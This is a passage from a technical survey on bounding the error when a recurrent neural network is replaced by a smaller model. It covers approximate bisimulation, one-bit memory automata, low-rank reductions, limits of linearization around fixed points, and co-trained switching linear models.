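| 2 | 10 | 14.1 | 14.7 | 17.0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.17 | 13 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.7 | 20 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 10 | 17.3 | 36 | 22.5 |

The average bounds are close to the smallest possible values with two neurons, but with three they all exceed what the range allows. The networks don't account for this increase, which Donnarumma and colleagues present as consistent with the larger number of neurons. The slope of σ is at most 0.25 and each neuron has three incoming weights of at most 1, so the largest difference in any neuron never exceeds I/(1 − 0.75) = 4I. For I = 0.1, the Euclidean distance is therefore at most 0.69, whereas the average computed bound is 13. The bounds also varied widely between draws, with a standard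 deviation of 8 for that input. The search evidently returned poor functions, as it did in Girard and Pappas's example, where the bound was looser for a larger model than for a smaller one.

None of these tests used a trained network, since the weights were chosen by hand or drawn at random. Both networks in each pair had the same number of neurons, so the tests did not cover reduction, although the algorithm allows different sizes. The inputs were constant, whereas a bound for a network that processes a sequence has to hold for every allowed input sequence.

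### Trained networks with rounded weights

In *DiffRNN*, Mohammadinejad, Paulsen and colleagues (2020) closed two of these gaps by bounding the output difference between trained recurrent networks and handling the sigmoid and tanh without a polynomial. The two networks had to have the same structure but could have different weights. In the tests, the second network was a copy of the first with its weights rounded from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, a common way to save memory.

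For a simple network with recurrent weights W, and W′ in the copy, let h be the original network's previous state and δ the difference between the two previous states. The inputs to the units then differ by

W′δ + (W′ − W)h,

plus a similar term for the external input. The first term carries the old difference forward and the second adds a new error, the same split that leads to d/(1 − λ). The method computes an interval for each unit's difference, then finds how far σ(a + δₐ) − σ(a) can range when a unit's input a and the difference δₐ vary within their intervals. For LSTMs, where gates multiply states, it estimates these limits by numerical optimization. A separate solver then checks them, and the method widens any that fail until the solver can prove them.

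Tracking the difference between two networks directly gives much tighter bounds than computing a range for each network and subtracting. In a two-unit example, the new method showed that rounding the weights to whole numbers changed the output after two steps by between −0.34 and 0.54. An earlier tool for single networks gave a range of −1.91 to 1.93.

The test networks classified handwritten digits or recognized human activities from phone sensors. Each problem covered a small set of inputs. Either every input value could vary by 1% of its range around a test example, or three values could vary freely while the rest stayed fixed. Mohammadinejad and colleagues proved the required bound in these cases:

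| Network and data | Required ε | Typical output range | Problems proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, activities | 2 | −20 to 20 | 598 of 600 |
| LSTM, activities | 0.1 | −20 to 20 | 600 of 600 |
| Simple network, digits | 1 | −10 to 10 | 502 of 600 |

They could not prove any of the problems for LSTMs on digits, because the intervals became loose after two steps. They report that the method gives tight bounds only for one-layer networks and sequences of up to 20 steps. Interval arithmetic in effect uses the absolute values of the weights, so the bound may keep growing even when the network contracts. Rounding to 16 bits also changes a network far less than replacing it with a model of a few dimensions.

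### Networks of different sizes

Most bounds computed for actual reductions in size are for feedforward networks, which have no state and so can't accumulate errors over time. *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (2021) merges neurons whose values stay within a tolerance of each other and bounds the resulting change in output. *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks and Application to Assured Neural Network Compression* (2022) bounds the distance between the outputs of a network and its compressed version for the same input.

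*Stability-Preserving Model Reduction of Networked Lur'e Systems* (2024) derives an upper bound on the output error from reducing a network of connected systems, each of which combines linear dynamics with a fixed nonlinear feedback. The reduction groups the network's nodes into clusters. These systems are related to recurrent networks, but the result isn't about trained ones.

Shakib (2025), in *State dimension reduction of recurrent equilibrium networks with contraction and robustness preservation*, comes closer to the problem of explaining a network with a smaller model. A recurrent equilibrium network combines a linear system that holds the state with a layer of nonlinear units. Its training method guarantees contraction and also supplies the matrix P of a weighted norm in which the network contracts. The reduction picks a matrix T that turns each small state z into a full state Tz, and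 defines

G(z, u) = S F(Tz, u), with S = (TᵀPT)⁻¹TᵀP.

TS projects the full state onto the states of the form Tz. This projection never increases distances in the norm given by P, so G contracts at least at the rate guaranteed for F. This holds for every T with independent columns, even if z has a single component, so contraction alone is not evidence that G is accurate.

Shakib tested the method on a randomly generated network with 100 state variables and 100 nonlinear units. A reduced model with 10 state variables and all 100 nonlinear units followed the original network's output with errors less than a tenth the size of that output. Shakib measured the accuracy on ten random input sequences of 1,000 steps and left a formal analysis of the output error to future work.

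The relaxed condition on V would supply such a bound. Let V be the weighted distance between x and Tz. The one-step error d is then the largest weighted length of

F(Tz, u) − TS F(Tz, u),

the part of the next state that the projection discards, over all allowed z and u. The long-run distance is at most d/(1 − λ), and a constant that depends on the readout turns this into a bound on the outputs. With tanh units and bounded inputs, d is finite. The remaining work is to compute an upper limit on d, since P and a value for λ are already available from training.

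## Networks that hold memory

A network that stores a bit permanently isn't incrementally stable, because two copies that hold different bits never converge. It can still be approximately bisimilar to a very small model. Global incremental stability guarantees that a finite model exists, but an approximate bisimulation relation requires much less. The relation has to cover only the states and inputs to which the claim applies, and it can pair separate regions of the network's state space with separate states of the model.

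### A one-bit memory as an automaton

The simplest case is the one-unit network x⁺ = tanh(2x + u). Because its feedback weight is above 1, it has two stable fixed points when u = 0, at ±0.9575. *A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for long-lasting memory* (2020) describes a recurrent cell that uses the same principle, taken from neurons that a brief input can switch between two lasting states.

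As a reduced model, take an automaton with two states, high and low, whose outputs are 0.9 and −0.9. It receives the same input u as the network and responds to three commands:

- Hold, with u between −0.5 and 0.5, leaves the state as it is.
- Set, with u between 3.5 and 4.5, leads to high.
- Reset, with u between −4.5 and −3.5, leads to low.

The relation R pairs high with every network state from 0.8 to 1, and low with every network state from −1 to −0.8. The outputs of each pair differ by at most 0.1. Because tanh is increasing, the ends of each range give the smallest and largest next state:

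| Command | Network state before | Network state after |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | 0.8 to 1 | 0.8005 to 0.987 |
| Set | −1 to −0.8 | 0.905 to 0.994 |
| Set | 0.8 to 1 | above 0.9999 |

The remaining cases mirror these. After every command, the network is in the region that R pairs with the automaton's next state. So if the network starts in either region, R is an approximate bisimulation with ε = 0.1 for command sequences of any length.

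This proof checks only that each command takes each region into a single region, so it doesn't use contraction. The unit does contract within a region, by a factor of at most 0.72 per step, which makes finer models possible. Dividing each region into 36 cells gives a 72-state model with ε = 0.01, by the grid inequality η ≤ 2(1 − λ)ε, provided the model responds to the exact value of u and not just to the command.

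With only two states, ε can't be much below 0.1. Repeated inputs of −0.5 bring the upper state down to 0.802 and a set command raises it to almost 1, so any single output is at least 0.099 away from one of these values.

The range for hold is also close to the widest possible, since a steady input above about 0.53 removes the lower stable point. *Bifurcation and Stability Analysis of Bistable Neuromodules* (2016) maps the corresponding boundaries for a similar unit with an added decay term. When that unit's bias slowly rises and falls, the unit switches at different values on the way up and down, and between those values its state depends on its history.

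### A linear model of one stored value

The network's linearization at its upper fixed point, now with the input included, is

z⁺ = 0.9575 + 0.166(z − 0.9575) + 0.083u.

For states from 0.8 to 1 and inputs from −0.5 to 0.5, the linear model's one-step error is largest at z = 0.8 and u = −0.5, where the network goes to 0.8005 and the linear model to 0.8897, so d = 0.089. The contraction rate is the linear model's slope, 0.166. If both start at the same state, their outputs therefore never differ by more than 0.089/(1 − 0.166) = 0.107. The linear model may leave the range of states slightly, but the bound still holds because the model's slope is the same everywhere and the network stays inside the range.

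The bound is nearly exact. Under a constant input of −0.5, the network settles at 0.802 and the linear model at 0.908, a difference of 0.106. In the worst case, the linear model is therefore slightly less accurate than the automaton, which outputs 0.9 as long as the bit stays high.

It has an advantage over the automaton when the inputs are small. If |u| is at most 0.1, the bound falls to 0.021, and for u = 0 it is 0.012, as found earlier. The automaton's error is still about 0.06 at the fixed point.

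The linear model has no second stable state, so it can't follow a reset. Suppose both systems are at 0.9575 when an input of −3.5 arrives. The network goes to −0.92 and the linear model to 0.67. With no further input, the linear model returns to 0.9575 while the network stays near −0.9575. The bound of 0.107 therefore applies only between commands.

### Inputs outside the allowed set

The automaton's guarantee also has a limit that depends on the inputs. Suppose the network holds a low bit and receives a single pulse of u = 1.9, followed by zero input. If its state is −1, the pulse moves it to tanh(−0.1), about −0.10, and it then falls back to −0.9575. If its state is −0.8, the pulse moves it to tanh(0.3), about 0.29, and it then rises to 0.9575.

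The relation pairs both starting states with low, but no deterministic transition from low can match both outcomes. The model's final output is always at least 0.95 away from one of the two network states. The same split can happen with any single pulse between 1.6 and 2, because for each such pulse some state between −1 and −0.8 lands exactly on the unstable point at 0.

Other inputs between the commands can leave the bit dependent on the hold input that follows. A single pulse of 1.5 doesn't flip the bit if zero input follows, but it can move the network to −0.10, from where a hold input of 0.5 would flip it. A pulse of 2.05 moves the network from −1 to only 0.05, and a hold input of −0.5 would then send it back. The set command works reliably at any value from 3.1 upward. The inputs to exclude are therefore those with a size between 0.5 and 3.1.

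A nondeterministic model could cover a pulse of 1.9 by allowing a move from low to either side, with extra states for the transition. That would give a simulation, which is enough for a safety proof, but not a bisimulation of the same precision.

If every recorded pulse is close to 4, testing won't reveal the problem. Whether a pulse of 1.9 can occur depends on the network's surroundings, so any set of allowed inputs is an assumption that needs separate justification.

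### Several units

The same argument extends to networks with several memory units. Suppose two units, each with a feedback weight of 2, also receive each other's state with a weight of 0.1. Since no state exceeds 1 in size, each unit adds at most 0.1 to the other's input. The regions remain valid if the hold range shrinks to |u| ≤ 0.4 and the other commands are at least 3.2 in size. The two units have four combinations of regions, so a four-state automaton describes the pair with an error of at most 0.1 in each output.

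One can find finer models for larger networks by applying the matrix inequality of D'Amico and colleagues within a region, using the steepest slope of tanh in that region instead of 1. In the two-unit example, this slope is 0.36 and the weights can stretch a difference by a factor of at most 2.1, so the pair contracts at a rate of about 0.75.

*Recurrent neural network-based robust control systems with regional properties* instead restricts the total input of each nonlinear unit to an interval around 0, where the slope of a function such as tanh is at least 1 − 1/h. A larger h makes the design conditions easier to meet but shrinks the interval. Under mild assumptions, the conditions for a controlled network always have a solution in a small enough region.

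Such a condition can't prove that an uncontrolled memory unit retains a bit. With a feedback weight of 2, states move apart where tanh is steep, and the unit contracts only far from 0, where tanh flattens out. The proof therefore needs an upper limit on the slope.

One idea from the study carries over directly, the robust positively invariant set, which a system can't leave under any allowed disturbance. The range from 0.8 to 1 is such a set for inputs of size up to 0.5. *Regional stability conditions for recurrent neural network-based control systems* (2024) pairs regional conditions with an estimate of an equilibrium's basin of attraction, the set of states from which the network converges to it. An estimated basin is a natural place to look for a region, but the estimate usually assumes a constant input, so one still has to check the region under a task's changing inputs.

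### Precision that varies by region

So far, ε has been the same for all pairs of states. *Existence and Synthesis of Multi-Resolution Approximate Bisimulations for Continuous-State Dynamical Systems* (Coppola, Schnitzer and colleagues, 2025) studies relations in which the allowed error depends on the states, so a model can be precise near a danger zone and coarse elsewhere. The other conditions are the same as for an ordinary approximate bisimulation.

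Their simplest example is x⁺ = 2x with states from 1 to 16. Differences between states double at every step, so the system isn't incrementally stable, but it still has a 16-state model with ε = 1. The model divides the range from 8 to 16 into four intervals of width 2, the range from 4 to 8 into four of width 1, and so on down to 1. Doubling takes each interval exactly onto another. Because the intervals near 1 are narrow, errors that start there can double at each step and stay within ε until the state leaves the range.

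If the required precision varies from 0.5 at state 1 to 3 at state 13, a model with 8 states is enough. A uniform precision of 0.5 would require 32 states.

On the unbounded range from 1 upward, no model can keep the absolute error within a fixed ε, because differences grow without limit. A model can still bound the relative error, allowing an error of up to one third of the model's state, if it uses infinitely many intervals: 1 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 8 and so on.

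#### When such models exist

The existence results of Coppola and colleagues concern systems without inputs. They require incremental uniform boundedness, which means that two trajectories that start a distance r apart always stay within α(r) of each other, where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The distance need not shrink. A finite deterministic model then exists for any required precision if the domain is bounded and closed and meets one of two further conditions:

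- It lies inside the basin of attraction of one stable equilibrium.
- Every trajectory leaves it within some fixed number of steps, as in the doubling example.

The proof divides the domain into cells and follows the errors from cell to cell. Errors can grow only a limited number of times before a trajectory reaches a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium or leaves the domain, so small enough cells keep the final error below any target. Near the equilibrium, a level set of a Lyapunov function bounds a region the system can't leave.

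Coppola and colleagues state the result for all incrementally uniformly bounded systems, but the further conditions are necessary. For example, rotating a circle by an irrational fraction of a turn keeps the distance between any two points constant. A finite deterministic model must eventually repeat a cycle of n steps, while the rotation never returns exactly to an earlier point. The mismatch between the model and the rotation grows with each cycle until their positions are almost on opposite sides of the circle.

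The basin condition rules out treating all of a memory network's stored values at once. On the whole range from −1 to 1, the network x⁺ = tanh(2x) isn't incrementally uniformly bounded, because two states just above and below 0 end up 1.9 apart. On the range from 0.01 to 1 it meets the conditions, but a small difference near 0.01 can still grow about 39-fold before it shrinks, so the cells there have to be much finer than those near the stored value 0.9575. One can build a model for each basin and combine them.

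Within a single basin, these conditions amount to incremental stability. All trajectories approach the equilibrium at some common minimum pace, so any two also approach each other. The theorem therefore supports the automaton's approach of finding regions where trajectories converge and treating each one separately. Coppola and colleagues leave systems with unstable equilibria, such as the point at 0, to future work.

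#### Learning and checking the relation

Coppola and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds the model and the relation without a known Lyapunov function:

1. A clustering method groups sampled transitions and chooses a set of representative states. Each representative gets the cell of states closest to it, and the model moves from it to the representative of the cell that its true next state falls in.
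2. A learner enlarges the cells until, for every sample, a state in one enlarged cell moves into the enlarged cell of the model's next state. The enlarged cells form a candidate relation.
3. A solver searches the entire continuous domain for a state that violates this condition. If it finds one, that state joins the samples and the learner tries again.
4. If the learner can't meet the required precision, the algorithm splits the cell that failed and all cells that lead to it.

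The samples only help find a candidate relation. When the solver proves that no violation exists, the relation holds for every state in the domain.

For one linear system with two variables and ε = 0.5, the algorithm needed 171 states, while a grid based on a Lyapunov function needed 400. The algorithm doesn't always find the smallest model. On another linear system with ε = 0.1, it used 1,431 states and took 93 seconds, while an older method by Tazaki and Imura used 491 states and took 148 seconds.

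Coppola and colleagues present another example, x⁺ = 0.5x and y⁺ = 0.5y + 0.5x² with x between −0.5 and 3, as a system that lacks incremental stability. The algorithm found a 400-state model in 118 seconds. However, the system is incrementally stable on this domain, though not on the whole plane. The distance between two trajectories can grow at first, but |Δy| + 30|Δx| falls to at most 0.6 of its value at each step because x never exceeds 3. The doubling example is therefore better evidence that models can exist without incremental stability.

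The solver takes most of the running time. It is usually fast only for polynomials with fewer than about six to eight variables and a degree below four. It cannot handle a network with 100 tanh units, so one would first have to reduce the network to a few variables and deal with tanh separately.

### Slow directions over a limited time

A line attractor can't be divided into a few basins, because every point on it is a separate stored value. Along the line, λ = 1, so the error bound after k steps is V₀ + kd, as before.

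This bound still supports a relation that can change over time. Let R_k contain all pairs of states that differ by at most V₀ + kd. If differences never grow in any direction, every step from a pair in R_k leads to a pair in R_{k+1}. The relation keeps precision ε as long as V₀ + kd ≤ ε. For example, if both systems start in matching states (V₀ = 0) and d = 0.001, they stay within ε = 0.1 of each other for 100 steps.

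A time limit also helps when λ is slightly below 1. For the sentiment network with λ = 0.999, the factor multiplying d over an average 175-word review is (1 − 0.999¹⁷⁵)/(1 − 0.999), or about 161, instead of the long-run 1,000.

#### Approximate line attractors

Exact line attractors are fragile. Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, illustrate this with a continuous-time network of two ReLU units that inhibit each other:

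dx₁/dt = −x₁ + max(0, 1 − x₂)
dx₂/dt = −x₂ + max(0, 1 − x₁)

Every state with x₁ + x₂ = 1 and both values nonnegative is a fixed point. A small random change to the weights almost always destroys this line of fixed points. About three quarters of such changes leave one stable fixed point, and the rest leave two, with a saddle between them.

The line remains as a path along which the state drifts slowly. Suppose each unit gains a small connection to itself with weight a. While both units are active, the position p = x₁ − x₂ follows dp/dt = ap. If a is negative, the state drifts to the middle, and if a is positive, it drifts to one of the ends. The two cases have different fixed points, but in both the speed is at most about |a|. For a = ±0.001, the stored position changes by at most about 0.1 in 100 units of time.

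Ságodi and colleagues use a general theorem about such curves and surfaces of fixed points. It requires the surface to be bounded and to attract nearby states at a rate that stays above some positive minimum. After any sufficiently small change to the dynamics, there is then still a surface of the same shape close to the original, and it also attracts nearby states. Trajectories that start on this new surface stay on it, except that they may leave through its edges. The theorem doesn't specify how small the change must be, so it gives no numerical ε for a particular network.

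Ságodi and colleagues also prove a converse. If the drift along an attracting slow surface never exceeds η, a change of size at most η to the dynamics turns the surface into an exact attractor. This attractor is a reduced model whose error grows by at most η per unit of time, so the error after time t is at most tη. They state this bound for the average error over all stored values, but it also holds for each value separately, because a state on the surface can't travel further than its maximum speed times the elapsed time.

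#### Trained networks that store an angle

To see whether training produces such structures, Ságodi and colleagues trained networks to remember a direction on a circle or to track it by adding up turning speeds. They used simple networks with one of three nonlinearities, as well as LSTMs and GRUs. For each design, they trained ten networks at each of three sizes, from 64 to 256 units.

All solutions had a slow surface that matched the circular variable. Most had a ring of alternating stable fixed points and saddles. A less common solution had slow cycles, on which the state keeps moving.

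Training trials on the tracking task lasted 256 steps, and the average memory error after that many steps stayed below the bound derived from the maximum drift speed. Networks with similar errors at that point could have very different errors later. The average long-run error was roughly inversely proportional to the number of fixed points on the ring.

If n stable fixed points are evenly spaced around the ring, with saddles halfway between them, each stored angle drifts to the nearest stable point when there is no input. Its error therefore never exceeds 180/n degrees, or 22.5 degrees for n = 8. On a slow cycle, the angle keeps drifting, so the error can eventually reach 180 degrees.

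The best reduced model depends on the length of the task's delay. Over a short delay, an exact ring attractor is accurate because the stored angle has hardly moved. After a long delay, an automaton with n states is more accurate because the network has nearly reached one of its stable points. The automaton is least accurate at the start, when the angle may still be 180/n degrees from the nearest stable point.

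These experiments don't prove the bound for the trained networks. Ságodi and colleagues found the slow surfaces from simulated trajectories, fitted a smooth curve through selected points and measured the speed there. A proof would need an upper limit on the speed along the entire curve and on the effect of states slightly off it. It would also need to cover the inputs during tracking, since the bound tη describes only the drift without input.

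### Exact reduction of low-rank networks

Finding regions, basins or slow curves is much easier in two dimensions than in 100. In a low-rank network, such a reduction can be exact. Let W = MNᵀ, where M and N each have r columns, and consider the network

x⁺ = ax + MNᵀφ(x) + Bu,

where a is between 0 and 1, φ acts on each unit separately, and B contains the input weights. Everything that the network adds to ax is a combination of the columns of M and B. Split the state into a part s inside the span of these columns and a part p perpendicular to it. Then

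p⁺ = ap and s⁺ = as + MNᵀφ(s + p) + Bu.

The outside part p shrinks by the factor a at each step, whatever the input and whatever s does. If it starts at zero, it stays at zero. The state can then be written as x = Mκ + Bv, where the smaller variables κ and v follow

κ⁺ = aκ + Nᵀφ(Mκ + Bv) and v⁺ = av + u.

This reduced model has r variables plus one for each input, however many units the network has. The relation that pairs (κ, v) with the network state Mκ + Bv is an exact bisimulation if the model's output is C(Mκ + Bv).

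*Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues, 2024) uses the same reduction in continuous time for networks that start in the span. *Learning reveals invisible structure in low-rank RNNs* (2026) uses the smallest version, a linear rank-one network with one input and a zero initial state, which two variables describe completely.

#### Starts outside the span

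If p doesn't start at zero, it affects s through φ(s + p), although s never affects p. *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks* (2023) describes the same one-way influence. The resulting error fades along with p in a contracting network, but in a memory network p can permanently change the stored value even if it soon vanishes.

For example, take the rank-one network

x₁⁺ = 0.5x₁ + 0.75 tanh x₁ + 0.25 tanh x₂
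x₂⁺ = 0.5x₂ + 0.75 tanh x₁ + 0.25 tanh x₂.

The span contains the states with x₁ = x₂, and the difference between the two units halves at every step. Inside the span, their common value κ follows κ⁺ = 0.5κ + tanh κ, which has stable fixed points at about ±1.9. If the network starts at (−0.9, 1.1), the average of its two units is 0.1. A reduced model that starts at κ = 0.1 rises to 1.9, but the network's average goes to −0.29, then −0.58, and settles at −1.9.

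The exact reduction therefore holds only for a restricted set of initial states. Networks that always start at zero meet this restriction because zero is in the span, but noise can keep pushing the state out of the span. In the model analysed in *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, such noise lowers the average slope of the nonlinearity. This weakens the feedback that maintains a fixed point, so the connections have to be stronger to compensate.

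#### Networks that close from any start

The restriction disappears when the nonlinearity acts after the weights, as in the basic network x⁺ = tanh(MNᵀx + Bu). With κ = Nᵀx,

κ⁺ = Nᵀ tanh(Mκ + Bu).

The right-hand side depends on the network only through κ, so the reduced dynamics are exact from every starting state. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues, 2025) draws this distinction between the two designs in continuous time.

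The readout Cx may not be a function of κ, but one can add the output to the model as an extra variable y, with y⁺ = C tanh(Mκ + Bu). The model with state (κ, y) is then exactly bisimilar to the network if it starts at (Nᵀx₀, Cx₀). With two latent variables and one output, this model has three variables.

Dinc and colleagues trained a rank-2 network of this kind to store two bits that could be changed by brief pulses on two input channels. Its two latent variables had four stable fixed points, one for each combination of bits. An input to the first channel removed two of these points, just as a large enough input removes one of the two stable fixed points in the one-unit memory.

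Pals and colleagues can find every fixed point of a low-rank network with piecewise-linear units. A network of 100 ReLU units has up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive units, each with its own linear rule, but at most 5,051 of them occur in any one plane through the state space. All fixed points of a rank-2 network without input lie in the plane spanned by M, so solving at most 5,051 small linear systems finds them all. The usual search, which minimizes q, can't guarantee a complete list.

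Low rank doesn't produce long memory by itself. Ságodi and colleagues note that a rank-2 network can form an exact ring attractor in the limit of infinitely many units, but finite networks of this type always settle at a few stable points on the ring. Dinc and colleagues built networks with randomly drawn weights and units that respond within about a millisecond. These networks needed about a million units to store a value for around a second, and a thousand were not enough. One would expect this from sampling error, because a memory 1,000 times slower than its units needs feedback accurate to about one part in 1,000, and the error from n random weights falls only as 1/√n.

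#### Trained networks of full rank

Most trained weight matrices have full rank. *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (2022) points out that they may still have a low effective rank, with a few strong directions and many weak ones. One can keep the r strongest directions and reduce the truncated network exactly. The remaining error comes from the dropped weights.

For a tanh network, these weights have the same effect as an extra input, because

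tanh(Wx + Bu) = tanh(W_r x + Bu + (W − W_r)x),

where W_r is the truncated matrix. The length of the extra term is at most σ√n, where σ is the largest singular value that the truncation removed and n is the number of units. For 100 units and σ = 0.01, this is 0.1.

In a memory network, the dropped weights act as an added input, which the regions around the stored values must tolerate. The regions of the one-unit memory remain valid for any hold input up to 0.5, so if the dropped weights use up 0.1 of this range, external inputs of up to 0.4 are still safe. If a network's regions tolerate only 0.05, the same truncation leaves no guarantee, and the reduced model may store a different value from the network.

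## Linearizations around fixed points

A linearization around a fixed point is exact at that point, and its error grows with distance. Using it as a reduced model requires knowing how far from the point it stays accurate. Researchers usually justify linearization with the Hartman–Grobman theorem, which does not specify that distance.

### What the Hartman–Grobman theorem provides

Hold the input constant, choose coordinates in which the fixed point is 0, and let A be the Jacobian there. As *Hölder regularity of Hartman-Grobman theorem on vector bundle* (2026) states the theorem for maps, it applies if F is smooth with a smooth inverse near the fixed point and no eigenvalue of A has size 1. There is then a continuous and invertible change of coordinates σ near the fixed point such that

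σ(F(x)) = Aσ(x).

Mathematicians call F and A topologically conjugate, which is the form of topological equivalence that applies to maps.

Conjugacy meets one of the two conditions for an approximate bisimulation, which is that paired states have matching transitions. It pairs each network state x near the fixed point with the linear state σ(x), and every transition from one matches a transition from the other exactly. But it doesn't guarantee a bound on the difference between the outputs of paired states, because σ can stretch distances.

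The maps x⁺ = 0.5x and z⁺ = 0.9z are topologically conjugate. For positive x, the change of coordinates is σ(x) = x^0.152, which pairs the state 0.01 with the state 0.50. If both systems start at 1, they are at 0.03 and 0.59 after five steps. Their time constants are 1.4 and 9.5 steps, so conjugacy doesn't preserve the length of a network's memory. A network's Jacobian does give the right decay rates close to the fixed point, by the definition of a derivative, but neither it nor conjugacy bounds the distance between the network's trajectories and those of the linear model.

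The theorem also requires the Jacobian to be invertible, which excludes some networks that have an exact small model. In a low-rank network x⁺ = tanh(MNᵀx + Bu) with more units than its rank r, the Jacobian has rank at most r and so isn't invertible.

One version of the theorem does yield a precision. Write F(x) = Ax + h(x), and suppose that A shrinks some directions by a factor of at most c_s < 1 and stretches the others by at least c_u > 1. Suppose also that the remainder h never exceeds M in size, anywhere in the state space, and has a small enough slope. Zgliczyński (2014), in *Topological shadowing and the Grobman-Hartman Theorem*, shows that the trajectories of x and σ(x) then stay within α of each other at all times, for any α above the larger of

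2M/(1 − c_s) and 2M/(c_u − 1).

If the outputs are the states, σ is an approximate bisimulation with precision α. The first expression has the same form as d/(1 − λ), with M as the one-step error. (The factor of 2 is there because Zgliczyński compares any two maps between A and F. To compare F with A alone, M is enough.)

This result is hard to use for a trained network. The state of a tanh network stays bounded but Ax doesn't, so M is infinite unless F is replaced outside some neighbourhood by a map that stays within a bounded distance of Ax. The bound then holds only for trajectories that stay inside that neighbourhood. In the growing directions, σ(x) is the only linear state whose entire future trajectory stays close to the network's, so finding it requires knowing the network's future trajectory. If the network and its linearization start at the same state, they generally separate along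 those directions.

### Marginal and slow points

The theorem doesn't apply at a marginal point, where an eigenvalue has absolute value 1. The maps x⁺ = x − x³ and x⁺ = x + x³ have the same linearization at 0, z⁺ = z, which leaves every state where it is. But states near 0 converge to 0 under the first map and move away from it under the second.

An eigenvalue slightly below 1 satisfies the theorem's conditions, but the neighbourhood where the linearization is valid may be tiny. The linearization of x⁺ = μx + x³ at 0 predicts that every state decays if μ is between 0 and 1. The map also has unstable fixed points at ±√(1 − μ), and states beyond them grow. The prediction fails outside ±0.14 for μ = 0.98 and outside ±0.03 for μ = 0.999. Networks that retain information for a long time have eigenvalues this close to 1.

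The theorem doesn't cover slow points because they aren't fixed points. At a slow point the network takes a step of length √(2q), where q is the quantity the fixed-point search minimizes. Analysts usually leave this step out of the linear rule, which adds an error of that length at every update. In a network of 100 units, the threshold Maheswaranathan and colleagues used allows a step of up to 0.001.

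Some analysts choose slow points by rank instead of by a threshold. *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* (2025) samples 1,000 states from each of two memory periods in a task, searches for slow points, and keeps the 100 slowest from each period. It then linearizes for "sufficiently small perturbations", which does not specify how small they must be.

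### Switching to the nearest point

A collection of linearizations becomes a complete reduced model once a rule selects one of them at each step. The usual rule picks the fixed point closest to the current state. If xᵢ is that point, u* is the constant input used in the search, and Jᵢ and Kᵢ are the derivatives of F with respect to state and input at (xᵢ, u*), then

G(z, u) = xᵢ + Jᵢ(z − xᵢ) + Kᵢ(u − u*).

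The states closest to xᵢ form a region with flat boundaries, and the reduced model follows one affine rule inside it. The original network matches these rules only approximately, unlike the networks in the next section, which are exactly piecewise linear.

One part of the error is the Taylor remainder, the difference between F and its linear approximation. In a simple tanh network, let s be the difference between a unit's total input and its value at the expansion point. The second derivative of tanh never exceeds 0.77 in magnitude, so the linearization error for that unit is at most 0.385s². Halving the distance from the expansion point divides this bound by four.

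The external input also contributes to s, so a strong input causes a large error even if the state is exactly at the fixed point. If a pulse adds 3 to the total input of a unit that was at 0, the linear rule gives the unit a value of 3, while the network gives it 0.995.

Another part of the error arises at the boundaries, where the model switches abruptly from one rule to another, while the network's derivatives change gradually. In the one-unit memory network, for example, the rules for the middle and upper fixed points give 0.96 and 0.88 at their common boundary, but the network's next state is 0.74. If the model's state has drifted slightly from the network's, it may also cross a boundary a step too early or too late and follow the wrong rule for that step.

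Because of these jumps, G may not contract even if every Jᵢ does. Two model states on opposite sides of a boundary can be arbitrarily close and still move apart in one step. Using the network's contraction rate instead of the model's avoids this difficulty. The one-step error is then the distance between F and G at the same state, and it covers the boundaries as long as d is the maximum over all regions.

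A reduced model that linearizes around the nearest fixed point can also end up with the wrong stored value, because the network may converge to a stable point that isn't the closest one. The border between two basins of attraction runs through unstable points and is generally curved, so distance doesn't determine which stable point the network will reach.

### A switching model trained with the network

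In 2021 Smith and colleagues tried to remove these problems by training the network and its switching model together. Their model has the same linear form as G, but a second, two-layer network E computes the expansion point from the model's current state. The expansion point can therefore move continuously, without having to jump at boundaries.

The training loss is a weighted sum of four terms:

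- the network's error on the task;
- the switching model's error on the task;
- the squared step that the network takes from each expansion point, which pushes these points towards fixed points;
- the squared distance between the states of the network and the model at every step.

In both synthetic tasks below, Smith and colleagues weighted the third term by 100, the fourth by 10, and the task errors by 1 to 3.

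In the 3-bit memory task, each of three channels could send a positive pulse, a negative pulse or nothing at each step, and each of three outputs had to report the sign of the last pulse on its channel. In the context-dependent integration task, the network received two noisy signals and had to add up the one that a constant context input selected. Trials in both tasks lasted 25 steps.

For comparison, Smith and colleagues trained ordinary networks and linearized them around the nearest fixed or slow point. The table gives the average relative error on held-out trials, with its standard deviation over ten trainings:

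| Task | Network | Nearest-point model, one step ahead | Co-trained model, whole trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-bit memory | GRU, 100 units | 0.290 ± 0.021 | 0.036 ± 0.004 |
| Context-dependent integration | simple network, 128 units | 0.385 ± 0.038 | 0.0091 ± 0.0004 |

In the error comparison, the nearest-point model restarted from the network's true state at every step because its trajectories diverged in longer runs, while the co-trained model ran through the whole trial without restarting. This favoured the nearest-point model, but its average error was still 8 times as large as the co-trained model's in the first task and 42 times as large in the second.

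An average error of 29% after a single step is far too large for a useful bound. In the memory task, the inputs probably cause much of this error. Both models are expansions around zero input, but each channel sent a pulse on two thirds of steps. If the channels are independent, at least one pulse arrived on 26 of every 27 steps.

The co-trained model did better partly because co-training changed the network. An ordinary GRU solved the memory task with stable fixed points at the corners of a cube, one for each combination of bits, and saddles between them. The co-trained GRU used eight marginally stable points, typically with two or three eigenvalues within 0.025 of 1. When Smith and colleagues started co-training from the weights of a trained ordinary GRU, its fixed points also changed to this arrangement. So in this task, the linear model explains only the network that co-training produced.

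The ordinary and co-trained networks learned essentially the same solution, both in the integration task and in a test on recordings of 202 neurons from a monkey making reaching movements. In the monkey recordings, the co-trained model used the same linear dynamics at every step of every trial, so switching was unnecessary.

The linear model clearly explained the memory task. At each of the eight fixed points, Smith and colleagues compared the slow directions of the dynamics with the effect of each possible pulse. Only pulses that should flip a bit had an effect along those directions, and the other pulses did not change the stored bits.

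However, the co-trained system does little to reduce the network. It has as many state variables, plus the weights of E, so checking a property on it is no easier than checking it on the network.

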